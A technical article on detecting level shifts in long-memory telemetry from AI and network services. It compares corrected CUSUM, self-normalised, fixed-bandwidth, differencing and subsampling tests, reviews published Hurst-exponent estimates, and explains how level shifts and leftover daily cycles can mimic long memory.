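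The same correction exists for the Wilcoxon rank test. In *Subsampling for General Statistics Under Long Range Dependence*, Betken and Wendler (2015) ran that test with an estimated H on Gaussian and heavy-tailed series of 300 and 500 points, and its false-rejection rate ranged from 2.6 to 36.0 percent. They suspect the scaling is the cause, because H is an exponent on n and a small error in H becomes a large error in the statistic. An error of 0.05 in H, which makes a week's threshold about 20 percent too low, is little more than one standard error.

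### Self-normalisation

Self-normalisation avoids estimating V. For each possible split k, the analyst divides the CUSUM gap by a measure of how far the data wander within the two parts:

G_k = |S_k − (k/n)S_n| / √((1/n)(Σ A_t² + Σ B_t²))

A_t is the running sum of the first part's deviations from its mean, and B_t is the same sum for the second part. The numerator and denominator both grow like n^H, so the growth cancels. When k is the true change-point, a single lasting shift does not affect the denominator, because each part has a constant mean.

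The critical value still depends on H, but only slightly. For a version of the statistic that allows two changes, Betken and Wendler give 5 percent critical values of 27.6 at H = 0.8 and 30.1 at H = 0.9. An error of 0.05 in H therefore changes the critical value by less than 5 percent.

False rejections stay close to 5 percent as a result. *Simulation Change in Mean* covers a self-normalised sup-Wald test, which compares the means before and after every possible split and takes the largest standardised difference. With an estimated d, the test rejected 4.6 to 5.6 percent of unchanged series for every combination of d (0, 0.2 or 0.4) and series length (100 or 400 points). The self-normalised Wilcoxon test also had a false rejection rate close to 5 percent on Betken and Wendler's Gaussian series, but it rejected too often on their heavy-tailed series.

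The method loses power when a fault begins and ends within the telemetry record. No single split then gives both parts a constant mean, so the shift inflates the denominator of the test statistic. The version for two changes addresses this by trying pairs of splits. Betken and Wendler expect the same loss of power for gradual changes and for series whose variance changes.

### Fixed bandwidths

In the usual theory of the Bartlett estimate, the bandwidth's share of the record shrinks towards zero as the record grows, so the estimate converges to the true long-run variance. A fixed-b test keeps the bandwidth at a constant share b of the record, usually a tenth. For a week of five-minute data, that is 202 lags, or about 17 hours. The variance estimate then stays random however long the record is, and the critical values account for this. A fixed-m test takes the same approach but estimates the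 variance from a fixed number of low frequencies, usually ten. For both tests, the analyst needs an estimate of d to choose the critical value. Self-normalisation is closely related and corresponds to b = 1.

In Wenger's tutorial, two fixed-m CUSUM tests rejected the hypothesis of no shift in 1.6 to 4.6 percent of series without a shift and 77 to 100 percent of series with one. This was an easy trial, with d at 0.1 or 0.2 and a shift that was twice the standard deviation of the shocks and always came in the middle. The series had 50 or 100 points, equivalent to four or eight hours of telemetry. At those lengths, the standard error of the estimated d is 0.11 to 0.14, about as large as d, so the trial is a weak test of whether the correction for memory works.

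Wenger and Leschinski, in *Fixed-Bandwidth CUSUM Tests Under Long Memory*, report that these tests control false rejections and detect more shifts than competing tests. The longer series in *Simulation Change in Mean* only roughly support the claim about false rejections. With 500 points and d = 0.2, one fixed-b version rejected 10.6 percent of unchanged series, and the two fixed-m versions rejected 7.4 and 8.2 percent. Each rate is based on 500 series, which gives a standard error of about one percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the 10.6 percent rate.

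Wenger distinguishes two versions of each test. Type A is better at detecting shifts in the middle of the record and type B at detecting shifts near either end. Type B would therefore suit an operator who mainly wants to know about recent changes.

### Differencing the memory away

The simple CUSUM changes the data instead of the test. It uses fractional differencing, which subtracts from each point a weighted sum of all earlier points, with weights chosen to remove the long memory. At d = 0.4, the weights on the four preceding points are 0.4, 0.12, 0.064 and 0.042, starting with the most recent. If d is right, the differenced series has short memory, and the ordinary CUSUM applies with its ordinary threshold. In *Simulation Change in Mean*, the simple CUSUM rejected 2.6 to 6.8 percent of unchanged series, again with the true d. Underestimating d by 0.05 leaves memory of d = 0.05 in the differenced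 data, which makes a typical CUSUM gap about a quarter too large over 500 points.

Differencing also removes most of the shift. At d = 0.4, a lasting shift keeps its full size at the first point, but only 25 percent remains after an hour and 7 percent after a day. The ordinary CUSUM is poor at detecting a spike that fades like this.

Iacone, Leybourne and Taylor (2017), in *Testing for a Change in Mean under Fractional Integration*, solve this problem by differencing a step function in the same way as the data and fitting the resulting faded shape at each possible starting time. They then take the largest test statistic. For every d they examined between −0.4 and 0.4, the test had more power in large samples than the self-normalised and fixed-b sup-Wald tests, and its advantage was greatest when d was far from zero.

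The test requires the analyst to estimate both d and the long-run variance of the differenced series. Its large-sample theory also requires the error in the estimate of d to shrink faster than n^(−d). A local Whittle estimate with m = n^0.65 meets that condition only for d below about 0.32. Iacone and colleagues calculated power with d known, so their results don't show how often the test would raise false alarms on a short record when d is estimated.

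### Critical values from the record itself

Subsampling can remove the need to know d. The analyst computes the test statistic on every block of l consecutive points and uses the 95th percentile as the critical value for the whole record. Each block keeps the dependence of the original series, and most blocks don't contain the change-point if there is one. Betken and Wendler proved that this works for a broad class of long-memory series built from Gaussian noise, provided that the statistic has a limiting distribution. Self-normalised statistics meet that condition without requiring H. For 2,016 points, a block length of √n is 44 points, or under four hours.

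On 300 points of fractional Gaussian noise with H = 0.6, the self-normalised Wilcoxon test falsely rejected 6.4 percent of the time with blocks of 17 points and 4.4 percent of the time with the theoretical critical values. Using the blocks raised detection of a half-standard-deviation shift in the middle of the record from 42 to 57 percent. For a shift of one standard deviation a quarter of the way through, detection rose from 52 to 74 percent. Some of that gain comes from the higher false-rejection rate, but blocks of 9 points still detected 70 percent of those early shifts with only 4.1 percent false rejections.

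Even with subsampling, the Wilcoxon test without self-normalisation remained unreliable, with false rejection rates ranging from 1.1 to 20.8 percent. Betken and Wendler recommend against using that version.

They also tested a 1989 recording of Ethernet traffic at the research company Bellcore. The self-normalised test found no change in the mean at the 10 percent level, either with the theoretical critical values for any H between 0.5 and 1 or with any of seven block lengths. Coulon, Chabert and Swami had earlier found several changes in the same data, but their method also responds to changes in the dependence of the noise. Nobody knows whether the mean changed, so we can't tell from this recording which analysis is right.

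### How much power the repairs cost

The table compares the redesigned tests on records of 500 points (42 hours of five-minute telemetry) with a shift in the middle. All values come from *Simulation Change in Mean*. The values for the memory-corrected CUSUM and the simple CUSUM are averages over three runs.

| Test | d used by the test | Shift, in shock standard deviations | False rejections at d = 0.2 and 0.4 | Detections at d = 0.2 and 0.4 |
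|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-corrected CUSUM | true | 1 | 4.9%, 4.7% | 99%, 31% |
| Simple CUSUM, differenced data | true | 1 | 5.3%, 4.9% | 99%, 27% |
| Self-normalised sup-Wald (400 points) | estimated | 1 | 4.8%, 4.6% | 56%, 13% |
| Fixed-b CUSUM, type A | estimated | 1.04 and 1.2 | 10.6%, 7.2% | 97%, 45% |
| Fixed-b CUSUM, type B | estimated | 1.04 and 1.2 | 6.6%, 5.2% | 89%, 32% |
| Fixed-m CUSUM, type A | estimated | 1.04 and 1.2 | 7.4%, 5.6% | 96%, 38% |
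| Fixed-m CUSUM, type B | estimated | 1.04 and 1.2 | 8.2%, 5.0% | 94%, 35% |
| Memory-corrected Wilcoxon | true | 2 | 2.8%, 8.2% | 100%, 91% |
| Self-normalised Wilcoxon | true | 2 | 6.0%, 5.0% | 100%, 63% |

The shift size varies between rows. For the fixed-bandwidth tests, the code sets the shift to the sample standard deviation of each series, which averages about 1.2 shock standard deviations at d = 0.4. These tests may therefore appear to outperform the memory-corrected CUSUM partly because their shifts were easier to detect. The self-normalised sup-Wald test had fewer data points and had to estimate d, and a shift biases that estimate upwards.

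The two Wilcoxon rows allow a fairer comparison, because both tests had the true d and the same shift. At d = 0.4, self-normalisation reduced the detection rate from 91 to 63 percent and the false-rejection rate from 8.2 to 5.0 percent. Betken and Wendler (2020), in *Rank-based change-point analysis for long-range dependent time series*, call this "better size but less power", where size is the false-rejection rate.

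All the tests lose power as memory lengthens. This is partly because the series varies more, which makes a given shift relatively smaller. A shift of one shock standard deviation equals 0.95 standard deviations of the series at d = 0.2 but 0.69 at d = 0.4, which explains only part of the drop in power. Extra data helps little. At d = 0.4, the memory-corrected CUSUM detected 26 percent of shifts in series of 250 points and 37 percent in series of 1,000.

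A rank test seems the better choice for telemetry with extreme values. In simulations by Dehling and colleagues, their rank test had slightly less power than a comparison of means on Gaussian data and more on heavy-tailed data. Betken and Wendler's 2020 simulations included Cauchy noise, which has such heavy tails that it has no mean. In that noise, the self-normalised CUSUM detected barely more than 5 percent of shifts, whatever their size, while the rank tests detected far more.

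One exception is series in which only the size of the fluctuations has long memory, while the values themselves are uncorrelated. Betken and Kulik (2017) proved in *Testing for Change in Stochastic Volatility with Long Range Dependence* that, for these series, the ordinary CUSUM test for a change in the mean typically keeps its short-memory behaviour, whereas the Wilcoxon test does not. Operators should therefore check the autocorrelations of the residuals themselves before correcting for long memory.

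### A recent method outside its guarantees

Many newer detectors allow for autocorrelation but not for long memory. *SCAN* (Prabashwara, Menéndez and colleagues, 2026) presents an offline method for finding several changes in series of up to a million points. The method compares the data's distributions in adjacent windows, flags pairs that differ by more than a bootstrap threshold, and then estimates where in each flagged region the change occurred. It runs with seven window sizes and keeps only changes detected with at least half of them. The proofs assume that dependence fades exponentially.

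Prabashwara and colleagues also simulated fractional ARIMA series with d = 0.35, which violate this assumption. False detections increased, particularly at the default voting threshold of one half. The estimated changes matched the true ones less well than under short memory, even with large mean shifts of 2 to 6 standard deviations of the shocks. Requiring more window sizes to agree reduced the problem and made results more stable on long series. SCAN's precision, the share of its detections that were real, fell under long memory but remained competitive with two older methods in trials where mean and variance changed together.

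The bootstrap explains much of this. It builds artificial records from short blocks of the data, so it reproduces correlations only within a block. For two windows of w points each, SCAN uses blocks of about (2w)^(1/3) points. On a series of 10,000 points, even the largest windows give blocks of only ten points, or 50 minutes of telemetry. The artificial records lose slower fluctuations, so the threshold is too low. Betken and Wendler note that Lahiri showed earlier that the moving block bootstrap, a popular related method, can fail under long memory.

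SCAN also draws too few bootstrap samples for the number of comparisons it makes. With windows of 30 points, a series of 10,000 points needs 332 comparisons. To keep the overall false-detection probability at 5 percent, the probability for each comparison can be no higher than 0.015 percent, but SCAN's 400 bootstrap samples can't measure probabilities much below 0.25 percent. The vote must therefore prevent many of the false detections, which may be why the results depend so strongly on its threshold.

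### From finished records to live monitoring

All the redesigned tests above, and SCAN, need a complete record. An operator can rerun one every day on the latest week, but each run is another chance of a false alarm. For 1,000 series, a daily test at the 5 percent level gives 50 false alarms a day on average, even if its false-rejection rate is exactly right. Limiting them to two a day requires a level of 0.2 percent, but the memochange tests mostly come with critical values for only 10, 5 and 1 percent. Simulations with 500 series are also too small to verify a 0.2 percent rate, since a correct test would reject only one series on average.

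Reruns are also slow to find recent changes. By default, the memochange tests look for a change-point only in the middle 70 percent of the record, which excludes the last 25 hours of a week-long record. A shift in those hours can still affect the statistic at earlier splits, but it has much less effect there.

Some self-normalised methods work online. Betken and Wendler (2020) cite CUSUM-type monitoring methods by Dette and Gösmann (2019) and by Chan, Ng and Yau (2018). An operator using such a method on long-memory telemetry would need thresholds that account for H, since the offline critical values rise with H.

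Fractional differencing uses only past values, so it also works online, but here too the shift fades and becomes harder to detect. With d = 0.3 (H = 0.8), a lasting shift of one standard deviation of the series starts at 1.15 shock standard deviations in the differenced data, then falls to 0.51 after half an hour and 0.16 after a day. The textbook CUSUM subtracts 0.5 at each check, so the shift adds only about 1.4 to the sum before it fades below 0.5, well short of the threshold of 5.

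A CUSUM matched to the fading shape should do much better. For each starting time, it sums the log-likelihood ratios of the differenced data with and without the faded shift, and it raises an alarm when the largest sum exceeds h. If the noise is Gaussian and the operator knows d, the noise variance and the normal mean, the false-alarm rate is at most e^(−h) per check for any d. At h = 5, that means at most two false alarms a day per series. A rough calculation from the average increments gives a delay of 68 checks, or between five and six hours. The plain CUSUM takes 50 minutes on independent noise, and at least 20 hours at H = 0.8 once its threshold is high enough.

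The usual delay formula doesn't apply to this detector, because the average increment shrinks towards zero as the differenced shift fades. At H = 0.8, halving a small shift multiplies the delay by about 32, as it does for the plain CUSUM.

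## What measurements of AI and network traffic show

A test's right threshold and its detection delay both depend strongly on H, so an operator needs to know H for each kind of telemetry. Network engineers have measured H in network traffic many times since the early 1990s. For AI platforms, the only published estimates appear to be for machine-learning job arrivals, and they lie between 0.50 and 0.64.

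### Ethernet traffic at Bellcore

*On the Self-similar Nature of Ethernet Traffic* (Leland, Taqqu and colleagues, 1994) analysed hundreds of millions of packets recorded on office networks at Bellcore between August 1989 and February 1992. Packet counts looked about as bursty in units of 100 seconds as in units of 10 milliseconds, a property called self-similarity. The traffic models of the time had predicted that the counts would look like independent noise after averaging over a few hundred milliseconds.

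To estimate H, Leland and colleagues averaged each series over blocks of m points and measured how fast the variance of the block means fell as m grew. For long-memory noise this variance falls like m^(2H−2), so its plot against m on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope 2H − 2. Byte counts for 360,000 intervals in one ordinary hour in August 1989 gave a slope of about −0.40, so H = 0.80. Two other methods gave 0.79 and 0.82. Packet counts from ordinary hours in all four measurement periods gave values from about 0.85 to 0.95. H was higher in busy hours than in quiet ones, although engineers had expected traffic from more users to be smoother.

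These values describe fluctuations over milliseconds to minutes. Each comes from a single hour, which would contain only 12 points in telemetry recorded every five minutes. Leland and colleagues noticed a possible daily cycle in their coarsest plot, which covers 27 hours. An H of 0.8 within an hour of Ethernet traffic is therefore weak evidence about a service's request counts over several weeks.

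### How heavy tails produce long memory

The usual explanation assumes many independent sources that alternate between sending data and being idle. It also assumes that the lengths of the sending periods are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability that a period lasts longer than x falls like x^(−α), with α between 1 and 2. The average length is then finite but the variance is infinite, and very long periods are fairly common.

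Such periods create correlation because one long period raises the traffic at both its beginning and its end. If a source is sending at a random moment, the probability that the same period lasts at least k more steps is proportional to k^(1−α). The autocovariance of the traffic falls at this rate too. Setting 1 − α equal to 2H − 2, the exponent for long-memory noise, gives:

H = (3 − α)/2

If sending and silent periods have different tails, the smaller α determines H. Only one of the two needs a heavy tail to produce long-range dependence, as *Reduced long-range dependence combining Poisson bursts with on–off sources* (2011) notes. The review *The Dynamics of Internet Traffic* (2008) gives the example of file sizes with α of about 1.2, which implies H of about 0.9.

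Adding more sources of the same kind leaves H unchanged, because the sum has the same autocorrelations as each source, but it makes the fluctuations smaller relative to the average. A service with 100 times as many customers has a tenth of the relative fluctuation, so a fault that removes 10 percent of its traffic is ten times as large in standard deviations. Large services can therefore detect such a fault much sooner, even if their noise has long memory.

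Whether the combined traffic from many sources resembles fractional Gaussian noise depends on how quickly the sources connect (Dombry and Kaj, 2010, *The on-off network traffic model under intermediate scaling*). If they connect quickly relative to the time scale of interest, the accumulated traffic follows fractional Brownian motion, whose increments are fractional Gaussian noise. If they connect slowly, it follows a stable Lévy process, whose increments are independent but have infinite variance. On a small service, occasional enormous values may therefore cause more problems for monitoring than long memory does.

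Individual answers are unlikely to be the source of long memory on a language-model service. Xiang and colleagues found that an exponential distribution fits answer lengths well for most of Alibaba's conventional language models. If running times are also exponential, the probability that a request is still running falls exponentially with time, which gives short memory. Serving software also caps the length of an answer. Correlations over days would have to come from customer activity, such as a company running documents through a model for a week. Nobody seems to have measured how long such activity lasts or whether the distribution of its durations has a heavy tail.

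The assumption that traffic comes from many similar sources is also doubtful. In 48 hours of traffic to one of Alibaba's smaller models, 29 of 2,412 customers sent 90 percent of the requests.

### Estimates from Alibaba's machine-learning platform

In *Analyzing Request Volatility in Cloud-based Machine Learning*, Zou, Deng and colleagues (2024) estimated H for PAI, Alibaba's platform for training and running machine-learning models. Their data cover two months in the second half of 2020 on a cluster of 1,800 machines with more than 6,500 GPUs. The logs have four levels: job, task, instance and machine. A job is a complete piece of work, such as training a model, and consists of one or more tasks. Each task runs as one or more instances, and the machine-level log holds resource measurements for those instances. At each level, Zou and colleagues sorted the timestamps and counted the requests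 per second.

The measurements used two estimators, the block-variance method of Leland and colleagues and the rescaled range. The rescaled range is closely related to the offline CUSUM. It is the difference between the highest and lowest values of S_k − (k/n)S_n, divided by the standard deviation. For long-memory noise it grows like n^H, so its growth rate gives an estimate of H.

| Level | H from block variances | H from rescaled range | Coefficient of variation of arrival gaps |
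|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 0.636 | 0.529 | 12.4 |
| Task | 0.629 | 0.558 | 13.5 |
| Instance | 0.548 | 0.567 | 35.0 |
| Machine | 0.563 | 0.504 | 39.0 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that all four levels have long-range dependence, because all eight estimates exceed 0.5. I don't think the estimates can support this. They have no confidence intervals, and one of them, 0.504, is practically the 0.5 expected for independent noise. At the job level the two methods' estimates differ by 0.107, and most of the eight estimates exceed 0.5 by less than that. The level with the longest memory also differs between the two methods.

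Zou and colleagues describe no step that removes daily cycles before the estimation, and deliberately left in outliers and noise. They cite an earlier study that found daily cycles in another Alibaba cluster, so PAI probably has them too. A leftover cycle can raise or lower estimates like these. The same problem affects their autocorrelation plots, which stay above zero out to a lag of 1,000. For counts averaged over 100 seconds, that lag is nearly 28 hours, and a daily cycle alone could keep the correlation from decaying.

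The true H could also be higher than the values in the table. Karagiannis and colleagues tested both methods on artificial fractional Gaussian noise and found that methods of this type underestimated H, typically by more than 20 percent.

Even the highest estimate in the table, H = 0.636, would mean a much smaller problem than H = 0.8. At that value, a week of five-minute points estimates the mean as accurately as about 250 independent readings, compared with 21 at H = 0.8. By Norros's approximation, an online CUSUM with the textbook threshold of 5 would be above it about 8 percent of the time when nothing had changed, instead of 0.7 percent. A threshold of about 13 would fix this but raise the average detection delay from 50 minutes to a little over two hours, which many operators could accept.

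Extreme values may be the more serious problem on PAI, because these calculations assume Gaussian noise. Zou and colleagues found that the request series were far from Gaussian and fitted them with alpha-stable distributions, which can have very heavy tails. The fitted tail exponents ranged from 0.60 to 1.17, and any value below 2 implies infinite variance. Their simulated series based on fractional Brownian motion had an average error of 109 to 294, compared with 0.8 to 1.3 for the alpha-stable model. If the variance really is infinite, the block-variance estimate of H is also doubtful, and rank tests are safer than tests based on sums.

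PAI in 2020 also differed from a chatbot. Its jobs included both training and inference, and one job could occupy many machines, so the estimates may not carry over to the requests that people and programs now send to language models.

### What language-model traces have measured

Three large studies describe requests to AI models. *BurstGPT* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) covers requests to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud from a regional provider with more than 3,000 users. Xiang and colleagues use data from Alibaba's worldwide model service. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from a global marketplace where customers choose among dozens of models.

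| | Wang and colleagues | Xiang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10.31 million | 3.54 billion | 1.48 billion |
| Period | 213 days | Four months, with one week or one month per model | Four months |
| Daily cycle in volume | Clear for conversations, absent for automated traffic | Clear | Not pronounced |
| Burstiness | Changes sharply within a day | Usually high, but low for reasoning and role-playing models | Differs by type and size of model |

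The daily cycle depends on who sends the requests. In Wang and colleagues' trace, conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4 peaked during working hours and on weekdays. API requests, which made up more than 90% of the total, came in bursts with no regular daily or weekly pattern. A seasonal model fitted to the combined series would describe only a small part of it, so an operator would do better to monitor the two separately.

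Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak cycle in their data to the marketplace's global customers. The size of the differences between one second's count and the next still followed a daily pattern, smallest around midday and largest late at night. If five-minute counts follow the same pattern, a monitor that uses one standard deviation for the whole day will raise too many false alarms at night and miss some faults at midday.

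All three studies measure burstiness. The usual measure is the coefficient of variation (CV) of the gaps between requests, their standard deviation divided by their mean. It equals 1 for a Poisson process, in which requests arrive independently at a constant rate. Xiang and colleagues often found values above 1 within 20-minute windows, but no single distribution described the gaps. A gamma distribution fitted best for the largest general model and a Weibull distribution for the medium one, while an exponential distribution could fit the smallest. Requests to a role-playing model were not bursty at any point in the day studied. CVs for two reasoning models were also mostly close to or below 1, partly because users read each answer before sending their next message, typically about 100 seconds later.

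Abrupt changes in rate often come from a single customer. In Alibaba's traffic to a model that accepts images, one large customer increased its requests nine hours into the record, and the image load jumped while the text load stayed constant. A change-point test on image load should detect this, and the alarm would be statistically correct even though nothing had failed. Monitoring the largest customers separately would help the engineer on call recognise this quickly.

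Zhang and colleagues compared the distribution of per-second counts in each five-minute window with that in the next. The distribution changed most for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and least for large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. This comparison can't show whether the level drifts over months, although Zhang and colleagues call the changes long-term shifts.

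Evidence about variation over months is limited. Xiang and colleagues' data span four months but cover each model for at most one month, or about four weekly cycles. Wang and colleagues' data cover 213 days, or about 30 weekly cycles. Only Nixon and colleagues' year-long log is longer. None of these studies appears to estimate the Hurst parameter, H.

### Why burstiness does not establish long memory

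The CV depends only on the lengths of the gaps between events, while long memory depends mostly on their order. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) shows this using data from the CME exchange. It counts events in bins of width τ and divides the variance of the counts by their mean. This ratio, the Fano factor, grows like τ^(2H−1), and the exchange data gave H = 0.74. Shuffling the gaps into random order left the CV unchanged but reduced H to 0.50.

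When the gaps between arrivals are independent and have finite variance, the Fano factor levels off at the square of the CV. If the CV is above 1, the counts vary more than Poisson counts but still have short memory. Gamma and Weibull distributions both have finite variance, so a good fit to either one is compatible with H = 0.5 however large the CV.

The log of Nixon and colleagues averages 58,000 requests per five minutes. If the gaps between requests at that rate were independent with a coefficient of variation of 3, which is very bursty, the five-minute count would have a standard deviation of about 720, or 1.2 percent of its mean, and successive counts would be almost independent. The textbook CUSUM works on such a series if the operator uses 720 for the standard deviation instead of the Poisson value of 240.

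Now suppose that requests arrive as a Poisson process whose rate varies by 10 percent around its average, following fractional Gaussian noise with H = 0.9. The gaps between requests have a CV of about 1.01, so the traffic isn't bursty by this measure. But the five-minute count has a standard deviation of about 5,800, nearly all of it from the slow variation in the rate. The textbook CUSUM would raise false alarms constantly, and an operator who relied on the CV would worry about the wrong service.

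A few unusual gaps can also produce a very large CV. Jobs on PAI arrived 5.7 seconds apart on average, so two months contain roughly 930,000 gaps. A single 19-hour interruption would account for their entire variance and give the CV of 12.4 in the table. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that outliers can inflate such measures.

Because the CV ignores the order of the counts, Zhang and colleagues also use the mean squared difference between successive per-second counts. For a stationary series this equals 2σ²(1 − ρ(1)), where σ² is the variance of the counts and ρ(1) is the correlation between neighbouring seconds. It doesn't measure correlations an hour or a day apart. The mean squared difference also rises with traffic. For Poisson traffic at one request per second, the per-second counts have a CV of 1 and a mean squared difference of 2. At 100 requests per second, the values are 0.1 and 200.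 Part of the contrast between small and large models in their data may therefore reflect how much traffic each group receives.

The share of traffic in the busiest seconds also needs cautious interpretation, because random arrivals alone can concentrate requests in a few seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that the busiest 5 percent of seconds contained about 9.5 to 18 percent of an hour's requests, depending on the type of model and the hour. A Poisson stream averaging one request per second would have about 17 percent of its requests in the busiest 5 percent of seconds.

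A changing rate is not enough to establish long memory either. Wang and colleagues refitted their gamma distribution every 20 minutes and found that its parameters changed sharply within a day. The parameters will also change like this if the rate varies but its correlation with past values fades within an hour, in which case the series has short memory. A lasting shift or a leftover daily cycle can also produce a high estimate of H without long memory.

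A single record of Internet backbone traffic can seem to support both a Poisson model and long-range dependence. Karagiannis and colleagues examined traces from 2002 to 2004 in which the gaps between packets were close to exponential and packet sizes were uncorrelated with the gaps, as a Poisson model requires. The same traces showed long-range dependence over longer times. They explain both findings with a Poisson process whose rate changes over time.

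The data needed to estimate H directly for language-model traffic are already public. Wang and colleagues' 213 days of data would give about 61,000 five-minute counts. With Wenger's bandwidth, the local Whittle estimate would have a standard error of about 0.014, small enough to easily distinguish H = 0.6 from H = 0.5. The analyst would first have to remove the cycles and check for lasting shifts.

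### Latency, errors and quality scores

Published estimates become scarcer as telemetry gets closer to the quality of a model's answers.

| Telemetry | Published estimates of H | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet traffic | About 0.80 to 0.95 in ordinary hours (Leland and colleagues) | Each covers only one hour |
| Machine-learning job arrivals | 0.50 to 0.64 (Zou and colleagues) | No confidence intervals, no stated removal of cycles |
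| Language-model request counts | None known | |
| Response times of cloud web services | 0.51 to 1.06 (*Modeling and predicting measured response time of cloud-based web services*, 2016) | Seasonal data, methods disagree |
| Language-model latency | None known | |
| Error rates of AI services | None known | |
| Quality scores | None known | |

The response-time estimates cover ten ordinary web services and no AI models. *Modeling and predicting measured response time of cloud-based web services* estimates H for each service with three methods and classifies seven of the ten as long-range dependent. For one service the estimates range from 0.81 to 1.06, although H must be below 1 for a stationary series. The paper treats differences of about 0.1 between methods as acceptable because the data are seasonal. All three methods give values above 0.75 for several services, so long memory in latency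 is plausible, but part of the apparent long memory may come from a daily cycle.

Language-model latency also varies with the lengths of prompts and answers. Xiang and colleagues found that the average prompt length for one model varied by a factor of up to 1.63 between times of day, and the average answer length for another by a factor of up to 1.46. Prompt and answer lengths can move in opposite directions. For Alibaba's medium-sized general model, prompts grew by 13 percent from midnight to the afternoon while answers shrank by 18 percent. The daily cycle in latency may therefore be quite different from the one in request counts, so operators should estimate it separately.

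Some of the long-range dependence in error rates may come from load. In Wang and colleagues' trace, more than 5 percent of ChatGPT conversation requests failed on average. When they replayed realistic traffic on their own server, bursts exhausted its memory and failures rose sharply. If high load persists for days, error rates may stay elevated too.

Long memory in the failure rate would be difficult to measure on a small service. ChatGPT conversations in that trace averaged 0.019 requests per second, or about six per five-minute interval, so a 5 percent failure rate gives one failure every 15 to 20 minutes. Most of the variation in such sparse failure counts is random counting noise. Karagiannis and colleagues found that adding independent noise to a long-memory series lowered the Whittle estimate of H by more than 20 percent in some cases. An estimate near 0.5 from sparse error counts therefore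 would not rule out long memory in the underlying failure rate.

Quality scores could have either kind of memory, depending on how the operator collects them. Suppose a daily evaluation asks a fixed model 1,000 freshly drawn questions, of which it answers 80 percent correctly. The choice of questions alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, and this noise is independent from day to day. Scores on real conversations also depend on what users ask, so if the mix of users drifts slowly, the average score will drift too, even when the model hasn't changed.

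Few operators have enough scores to tell which case applies. The local Whittle estimator needs about 1,200 scores to distinguish H = 0.6 from H = 0.5 by two standard errors. A daily evaluation takes more than three years to produce that many, and most operators will have replaced the model long before then. An hourly evaluation would take 50 days.

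## Telling long memory apart from level shifts and leftover cycles

All the usual estimates of H assume the mean is constant once the analyst has removed the cycles. If it isn't, the estimate can be high even when the noise has no memory. Statisticians call this spurious long memory.

Suppose a week of five-minute data is independent noise, except that the mean rises by one standard deviation at midweek and stays there. Points from the same half of the week tend to lie on the same side of the overall mean, so they look correlated. The sample autocorrelation is about 0.20 between neighbours, 0.20 at one hour and 0.11 at one day. In fractional Gaussian noise with the same correlation between neighbours, it would fall to 0.03 at one hour. The noise has a true Hurst exponent H of 0.5, but comparing the variance of single points with that of half-day averages gives 0.84, and the local Whittle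 estimate is about 0.85.

A leftover daily cycle has a similar effect. In a one-week record, it is at the seventh-lowest frequency, and the local Whittle estimate with Wenger's bandwidth uses the lowest 141. By a rough calculation, a sine wave with an amplitude of half a standard deviation raises the estimate for independent noise from 0.5 to about 0.84. An amplitude of a fifth of a standard deviation, which would be hard to see on a plot, raises it to 0.61, close to the highest estimates for Alibaba's machine-learning platform.

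### Fading trends and rare shifts

Harold Hurst reported in 1951 that the rescaled range of Nile water levels grew like n^0.75, whereas independent data would give n^0.5. Mandelbrot and Van Ness explained such growth in 1968 with a long-memory model. But Bhattacharya, Gupta and Waymire (1983), in *The Hurst effect under trends*, proved that short-memory noise with a small trend of the form c(m + n)^β gives the same result.

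Pillai's lecture notes *Long Term Trends and Hurst Phenomena* derive this for independent noise. In the rescaled range, the noise contribution grows like n^0.5 and the trend contribution grows like n^(1+β). When β is between −0.5 and 0, the trend eventually dominates and the measured exponent is H = 1 + β. A trend that fades faster (β < −0.5) leaves H at 0.5, and any trend that keeps growing (β > 0) gives H = 1.

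With β = −0.2, for example, the measured H approaches 0.8. If interest in a newly released model faded at this rate, 22 percent of the initial effect would remain after a week of five-minute points and 10 percent after a year. An analyst could easily think such a series had settled down.

Diebold and Inoue (1999), in *Long Memory and Structural Change*, made a similar argument about level shifts. They define long memory by the variance of the sum of T points, which grows like T^(2d+1). In one of their models, the level moves by a random amount with a small probability p at each step and otherwise stays constant. The variance of the summed level is then proportional to pT³. If p is proportional to T^(2d−2), this variance grows like T^(2d+1), as it would for a long-memory series with parameter d.

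In what they call a thought experiment, Diebold and Inoue assume that shifts become rarer as the record gets longer. Real shifts don't do this, but the experiment suggests that a record with only a few shifts will look like it has long memory. They checked this by simulating series that switch at random between two levels, 0 and 1, with independent noise added. Such a series has short memory because its true autocorrelations decay exponentially. In one series of 10,000 points, or about five weeks of telemetry, the level changed about every 2,000 points on average. The estimated d was 0.616, which means H = 1.12, above the limit for a stationary series.

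They also ran 10,000 simulations per setting and tested the hypothesis d = 0 at the 5 percent level. For records of 2,000 points, about a week, the rejection rate depended on how long each level lasted:

| Average time at each level | Records in which the test rejected d = 0 |
|---|---|
| 20 points (1 hour 40 minutes) | 27% |
| 100 points (8 hours 20 minutes) | 99.5% |
| 1,000 points (3.5 days) | 85% |

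The test is somewhat too sensitive, and rejected about 9 percent of series that were almost pure noise. More data help only once the record contains many switches. When levels lasted 20 points, rejections peaked at 49 percent for records of 400 points and fell to 19 percent at 3,500. When levels lasted 1,000 points, rejections were still rising at 3,000 points, where they reached 94 percent. If a service's level changes twice a week, it would therefore take months of data to show that its memory is short.

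### The test of Berkes and colleagues

Splitting a record at a level shift leaves two parts with constant means. Splitting a long-memory record leaves two parts that still have long memory. Berkes and colleagues built their test on this difference:

1. Find the most likely change-point, which is the k with the largest gap |S_k − (k/n)S_n|.
2. Compute the CUSUM statistic separately for the points up to k and the points after it, each with its own Bartlett estimate of the long-run variance.
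3. Take the larger of the two values, M_n.

The null hypothesis is short-memory noise with one shift in the mean at an unknown time. The alternative is a stationary long-memory series. Under the null hypothesis, the large-sample distribution of M_n is that of the larger of the maximum absolute values of two independent Brownian bridges. The critical values are 1.36 at the 10 percent level, 1.48 at 5 percent and 1.72 at 1 percent. Under long memory, both CUSUM values grow without limit as the sample size increases, for the same reason that the CUSUM of the whole record does.

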